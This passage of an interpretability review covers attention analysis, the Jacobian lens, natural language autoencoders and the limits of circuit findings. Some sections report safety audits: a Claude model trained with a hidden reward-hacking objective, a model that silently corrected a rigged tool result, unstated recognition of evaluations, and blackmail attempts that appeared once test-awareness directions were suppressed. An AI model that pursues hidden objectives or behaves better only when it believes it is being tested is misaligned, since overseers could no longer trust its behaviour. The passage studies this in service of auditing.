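*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for the directions in the head's own weights, without guessing them or using an autoencoder. In a toy model, a head's preference for one token over others broke down into a few terms only when features that mattered to the task were present. In Pythia, an open language model, the preference generally broke down into fewer terms as training progressed, which suggests the directions reflect something the model learned. However, the Pythia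 experiment used only one indirect-object sentence, and finding a direction doesn't reveal what it represents.

Several methods suggest that explaining why a head attends where it does often takes more than one dimension. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained a larger set of simpler heads to imitate an attention layer. Each simpler head copies information along a single direction, but its QK circuit has as many dimensions as an original head's, because performance dropped significantly with fewer.

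Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had similar trouble in *Progress on Attention* when they tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. They could not do this accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand features for various kinds of induction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that one-dimensional features are unsuited to the task, although a problem with training could also explain the failure. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that one dimension is enough for some kinds of information but not others, since categories took one dimension each and object names took nine or ten.

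Another option is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention link a gate that is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big).$$

A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas softmax alone always leaves a small weight. The researchers then continued training with a penalty on open gates, while keeping the model's loss close to its original value. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the links remained open and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo 7B, 0.44% remained open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

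With so few links, the circuits for particular tasks need up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than those in the ordinary models. This is a large improvement for anyone willing to use the retrained model, but it is less useful for explaining the original model, because the extra training may have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one.

### Attention superposition

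All these methods except the last aim to explain individual heads, or learned substitutes for them. That could be a mistake if models spread a single attention behaviour across several heads, each of which also takes part in other behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features spread across neurons.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention features spread across several heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a second network whose features could move information using any combination of the attention patterns in a layer, and another version in which each feature had to use a single head. At the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and the features were harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, an autoencoder covering the heads of two layers at once needed about half as many active features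 as two separate autoencoders with similar accuracy.

The researchers consider this significant evidence for superposition, but ask readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. A feature that can combine heads has more freedom than one that can't, so some improvement was likely even without superposition. The decline in interpretability is better evidence, since extra freedom alone would not obviously make features more meaningful.

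A head with several jobs isn't evidence of superposition either. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron can write in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head can write in many directions, so it could send line widths in one and years in another, and later components could distinguish them without using other heads. They don't know whether their line-width head works this way. They propose splitting it into three heads, one for each job, and checking whether the three together reproduce its output.

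As of May 2026, the researchers had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it made no sense in any single head but became clear when several heads were viewed together. The heads that help Claude place line breaks don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

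## Reading internal states as words

Attribution graphs take even trained people a long time to read. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words for each layer and token position, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about one activity vector. Both outputs are easier to read than a graph, but they only suggest what the activity represents and don't show how the model computed it.

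### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the model's final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones, because a model may represent a concept in one direction early on and in another by the end.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the remaining layers usually do. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, records by how much. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

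$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a state, they replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then apply normalisation and the final matrix $W_U$ as usual:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has two dimensions, and that the final matrix reads the first as "the" and the second as "spider". For the state (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "the" first. But if the remaining layers usually exchange the two dimensions and rescale them, then

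$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses the concept in that prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, for example, activity for "spider" might mainly promote "8". Averaging over many contexts should largely cancel out such effects, leaving the general tendency to make the model say "spider".

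Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers one prompt with "red" after working out that the subject is Mars. On this prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it gives fragments such as "vah". A third method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. It shows "red" almost from the start, but not the intermediate step, "Mars".

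The Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it just shows the next token. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". Its output can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model relates them.

### Testing the J-space

The lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combining enough of these directions can produce almost any state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the combinations that use only a few directions, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

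The researchers compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how the brain makes information available for conscious use. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing separately, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. The researchers tested for five corresponding properties: the model can report what is in the J-space, change it on instruction, reason with it, and use it for many different tasks, while routine processing does not depend on it.

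Most of the tests swap one word for another. If $V$ contains the directions for the two words and $c = V^{+}h$ gives the amount of each in the state $h$, the intervention is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

To test verbal report, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before Claude answered, and when they swapped it with "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This is the least surprising result, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output.

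Claude could also change the J-space on instruction. When it was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then "seven". Such words almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention the target. But mentioning the concept or the sum had nearly as much effect as an instruction to focus on it. Telling Claude not to think about the target hardly reduced its presence, though telling Claude that it was irrelevant did. The evidence for deliberate control is therefore weaker than the examples suggest.

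The reasoning tests resemble the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas case. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped the internal "spider" direction for the "ant" one, it answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that Claude first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

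These swaps show that J-space directions can change an answer, but other activity about the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In the table, a report counts as a success if the new word is among the five most likely outputs, and a two-step answer counts as a success if it is the most likely output.

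| What the researchers swapped | Verbal report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part had the larger effect in both tests, although it contained only about 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first and 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that even the rest of the vector works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The comparison between the two parts is the best evidence that the lens finds something special, because both represent the same concept.

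The evidence that many tasks can use the same representation is more mixed. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

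### Changing a report without changing behaviour

For the fifth property, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states at the tokens of the accompanying question. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

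The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, whether or not the answer depended on it, so a word's presence in the lens is not evidence that the model is using it for the task. The swap left the passage unchanged, so Claude could have continued it by reading the language from its tokens. The experiment therefore shows only that continuing the text doesn't depend on the J-space at the question. It may still depend on the J-space elsewhere.

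In a second experiment, the researchers returned to line breaks, which Claude places by tracking the number of characters in a line. While Claude was only continuing a text, no counts appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position did not move the line break, as expected if there was almost nothing to replace. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same replacement changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S". Claude can evidently hold the count in one form for formatting and produce another to answer a question.

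Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers left in place the directions for words that Claude was already likely to say next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were nearly unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

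However, translation and open-ended trivia also became much worse, and it isn't obvious why trivia should need flexible reasoning when multiple-choice knowledge questions don't. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues admit they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need it, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true by definition.

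### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic published invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two contributors, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. They call the work a landmark but point out several differences from the brain.

One is ignition, in which a stimulus strong enough to enter the brain's workspace triggers a sudden, self-amplifying response, while a slightly weaker one does not. The first draft of the research had not tested for this, so the Anthropic team blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the model's activity as a whole also switched, only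 somewhat less quickly than the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of about 25 active directions seemed high, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Many of those directions represent related words for the same thing. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the lens at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

Another difference is that loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and tokens may serve some of the same functions as these loops. They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

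In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. These representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used.
3. The stream is a global workspace in the full sense of the theory, connecting separate specialised modules.

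They consider the evidence for claim 1 strong and the evidence for claim 2 inconclusive. The Anthropic team found that J-space directions affect an unusually wide range of later components, but a tool that selects directions for their influence on the output would probably find influential ones even if those directions had little else in common. On claim 3, the team acknowledges finding no clearly separate modules. "Workspace" is therefore a reasonable name for what the representations do, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a single mechanism is responsible.

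These claims don't settle whether Claude has experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect that once science has explained access consciousness, no separate question about phenomenal consciousness will remain. Butlin and his co-authors modestly raise their estimate of the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain because experience may require a living body or some other condition that the tests don't cover.

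When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude described its own processing in a more detached, mechanical way. It also wrote more flatly about other people's feelings, such as those of someone opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so this result doesn't show that Claude's descriptions of its own experience are true.

### Reproductions and a refinement

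Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for his commentary. *JLence*, a separate project, rebuilt the method from its written description and ran it on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Three of its checks on the code matched exactly, and a fourth agreed to within about 1–2%. These checks confirm that the project calculates the Jacobian correctly, but they don't establish whether the J-space in these models has all five properties. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, also reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

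In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in *Circuits Updates*, introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight in the average, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The new version groups similar activity, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. The J++ lens also uses a different method of calculating derivatives, taken from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words.

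The J++ lens found known intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as a preliminary result. If it holds up, some swaps in the original tests may have failed because the directions were imprecise rather than because the model was working outside the J-space.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activity

A natural language autoencoder can express more than a list of words. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activity vector in place of a token and writes a description of it, without seeing the original text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both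 to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim V(h),$$

where $h$ is the vector, $z$ is the description that the verbalizer $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activity. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

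Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training never compares the description with the facts. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a passage about King Jungjong" whenever the text was about Korean dynastic records. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the right vector, and the reconstruction error would be small even if the text never mentioned the king. The two models could also develop a code that human readers can't understand.

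In early experiments without preparatory training, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, and first trained both models on the summaries it wrote. This kept the descriptions readable, but it also taught the verbalizer what a plausible description looks like before it had learned to describe the activity accurately.

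To test whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstructing the activity from the altered descriptions was only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew some of what the activity should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for tracking progress than for showing that the tool is uniquely useful.

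Invented details remained common, and their rate hardly changed during training. Another model checked the descriptions against the original text. Statements about the general topic were more accurate than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These checks cover only statements about the text. Statements about the model's reasoning matter most, but nobody can verify them by looking at the text.

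Interventions can partly check these descriptions. For the carrot couplet from the study of rhyme planning, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the edited words correspond to activity that can affect the rhyme, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the description, which included lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

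In one experiment, developers gave a Claude Haiku 3.5 model a hidden objective by training it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this objective without access to the model's training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. But the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. This knowledge helps in finding the objective but makes it harder to tell how much of the description came from the model's internal activity.

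### Three findings about Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They looked for separate evidence for what its output suggested, and the quality of that evidence varies.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before Claude replied in Russian. These references began before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with their answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. This is impressive corroboration, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about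 something outside the model. Retraining without those examples would have tested more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, Claude used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and Claude later attended more to this earlier answer than to the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where the number came from, but not their conclusion about Claude's intentions.

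The third finding was that Claude often represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never said that it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

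Nobody can directly observe whether Claude takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered Claude towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. This is weak evidence, because they had added activity associated with tests, and a working verbalizer should describe what they added. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic is a better check because it doesn't directly alter Claude's activity. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

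The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a scenario that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly said it was being tested in more responses than the measure flagged. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention testing.

The Jacobian lens provides more direct evidence from a similar blackmail scenario with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the prompt. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which Claude called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason Claude behaved well, but not the only one, because it still refused in the other 167 responses, mostly on ethical grounds.

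## What an existence proof establishes and what it leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs". A successful case study supports the claim that a specific mechanism affects the output of the model studied on the inputs tested.

A single case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. If one language model picks a rhyme before writing the line, then a model trained to predict the next token can plan ahead, even if no other model does. That case doesn't refute the weaker claim that language models rarely plan ahead.

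Even the existence claim depends on interventions in the original model, since a graph alone describes a copy. And three stronger claims don't follow from it:

- **The mechanism is common.** Claude had features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems that the researchers examined.
- **Other models share it.** When other groups looked for rhyme planning at the line break in open models, most of the models showed little or none.
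- **The account is complete.** In the question about Michael Jordan's sport, a route specific to Jordan promoted "basketball", and so did a general route that promotes naming any sport. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt. They say their published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that much of a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from the original activity. The error therefore isn't just noise, and the autoencoder may be missing the same kinds of structure every time.

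### Selection and denominators

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. They tried to choose each case before running the validation experiments, which should limit the bias toward publishing only cases where the interventions worked. But they still chose cases with readable graphs and interesting mechanisms.

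To judge how common a mechanism is, we need to know how many prompts the researchers tried and what they found on each. Suppose they trace 100 prompts, find the mechanism on 20, rule it out on 5, and can't interpret the other 75. The mechanism then operates on somewhere between 20 and 95 of the prompts. The 25 prompts they could interpret may be unusual, so we can't divide 20 by 25 and conclude that the mechanism operates on 80% of all the prompts. For example, attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so researchers are more likely to fail to interpret a prompt if the mechanism works by changing where heads attend.

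For the same reason, a failed search is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model uses some mechanism, and our method detects it a quarter of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43.$$

If a mechanism has a 0.5 probability of being present, and a method that detects it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.09. Repeating a search with a weaker method doesn't necessarily help, since the same tool may miss the same mechanism every time. Lindsey and colleagues say they would make only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe if their own method failed to find a dangerous mechanism.

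Searches across prompts tend to underestimate how far a mechanism generalises. Researchers look for features that recur, but because of feature splitting, different features can represent the same concept on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

### The cherry-picking objection

A transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, and researchers choose the prompts, labels and groupings. A sceptic might say that with so much freedom, they were bound to find a plausible explanation.

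In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn reply with an example from biology. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he had discovered something real, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples and never mentioned them. Cells were too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens. They call this the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study. They add that young sciences often have to start this way; for example, nobody could count white blood cells until someone had discovered cells.

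The reply works only if the pattern couldn't have come from somewhere other than the model. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Some of these maps look highly structured mostly because they reflect the original image. Similarly, an attribution graph looks tidy partly because of how it is made. Training forces the transcoder to use few features, pruning removes most of the connections, and people group and name what is left. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because tidying a diagram can't make the original model name the right city.

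So the biological reply is a good defence of existence claims that interventions support, but it doesn't help establish how common a mechanism is. Hooke's observations did not show that all plants and animals consist of cells. Biologists reached that conclusion only in the 19th century, after examining many tissues. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, but point out that numbers can mislead too. Their team once believed, based on summary statistics, that a change to autoencoder training was promising, until they looked at the features.

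Selection also happens across the field. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that progress requires stricter measures of success, but that nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than earlier ones. If so, researchers have more reason to announce a new circuit than to retest a known one.

### Whether the same parts recur

A direct test of generality is to find a circuit for each example of a task separately and check whether the same parts recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for five models and six tasks, including addition, identifying indirect objects and answering science questions, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they kept the 10% of the model's units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its examples.

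They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and compared the loss of accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more damage to it than removing another task's circuit.

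| Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Neither kind of circuit did well on both measures. Heads and MLP layers recurred from example to example, but largely because every task needs them. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits included the same 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which was an attention sink. The recurring neurons mattered to particular tasks but made up very little of the circuit for any one example.

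A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave results close to those for neurons. This makes it harder to generalise from one attribution graph, since another prompt from the same task may activate mostly different features. Those features may still perform the same function, however.

The component circuit also depended on the method, and changing the method changed it more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the study with a second way of estimating effects and found the same broad contrast between components and neurons. But the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared units as a fraction of all units in either circuit), while the main method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

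### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits can look different but work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees tokens such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and must predict D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and from a control set that mixed the bands. For each of the five conditions, they ran an automatic circuit search on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

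The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of 0.39.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections shared by every condition and added those unique to one band. The gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band the added connections came from, whereas connections that did something special for rare tokens should have helped mainly with rare tokens. Connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

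A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could by training small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

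This is convincing evidence that the Pythia models copy rare and common tokens in much the same way. It is less clear how far the conclusion extends, since copying is a simple task and the study did not look at features or token positions. The circuits also transferred imperfectly. In the largest model, circuits from rarer tokens scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits from common tokens scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger.

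*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the idea that different circuits are really the same mechanism. This preregistered study applied 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, including the search method, type of ablation and measure of success, to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers carry out the task and how many components take part.

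About half of the combinations produced no circuit. Of the 7,561 that did, 41% led to the conclusion that many components are responsible, mainly in early layers, and 28% to the conclusion that a few are, mainly in late layers. Two combinations chosen at random led to different conclusions 73% of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they named, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. The search therefore did better than chance, but not reliably enough for an analyst to trust a single circuit.

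Mahale also reasoned that if all these circuits captured one mechanism, they should get the same examples right. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence against a single mechanism than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest ones chose the right name about 51% of the time, too rarely to offer a rival explanation of how the model does the task. Agreement also stayed low among larger circuits, but the most accurate of them made so few errors that the measure mostly reflects which rare examples each one missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and mostly kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale varied the method, so both sets of results could be right.

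Attribution graphs depend on the analyst's settings too. *CIRCUS* (2026) points out that two pruning thresholds give two different circuits from the same graph. It therefore prunes the graph under many settings and keeps only the connections that survive all of them, which adds about 5.5% to the computation. This protects against an arbitrary threshold, but not against errors in the transcoder, because every pruned version comes from the same graph.

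### Two circuits that pass the same test

Even if everyone agreed on the settings, the evidence might fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine its value uniquely, and explanations of networks are often not identifiable in this sense.

Consider a network that should answer 1 when exactly one of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It has four neurons:

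$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

It answers 1 if $n_1 + n_2 + n_3 - 2n_4$ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| $a$ | $b$ | $n_1 + n_2$ | $n_3 - 2n_4$ | Full sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

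The pair $n_1$ and $n_2$ gets every answer right on its own by checking whether one input is on without the other. The pair $n_3$ and $n_4$ also does so, by counting the inputs that are on and cancelling the count if both are. Either pair would score perfectly if a researcher silenced the rest of the network, although the two pairs share no neurons and follow different algorithms.

The choice matters because two explanations can agree on every tested input and still disagree on a new one. For $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the first pair gives 1, so a researcher who had found only that pair would predict 1. The second pair gives −1, so the full sum is 0, and the network outputs 0.

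I built this example by hand, but trained networks have the same problem.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the same function, then tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 valid interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron.

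They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might implement them. In tests that swapped internal values, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations differ only trivially, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit counts as another working circuit. But the algorithms differed in substance, and choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which was right. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks that perform many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models.

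In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all connections outside it set to zero, each circuit still ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every example. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three.

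The paper argues that several mechanisms in GPT-2 work in parallel, unlike the backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Its results give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. Either both circuits depend on the few connections they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The three-connection circuit also suggests that choosing between two names is too easy a test. The study still shows that a perfect score is no evidence that a circuit is the only one.

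### One circuit, several mechanisms

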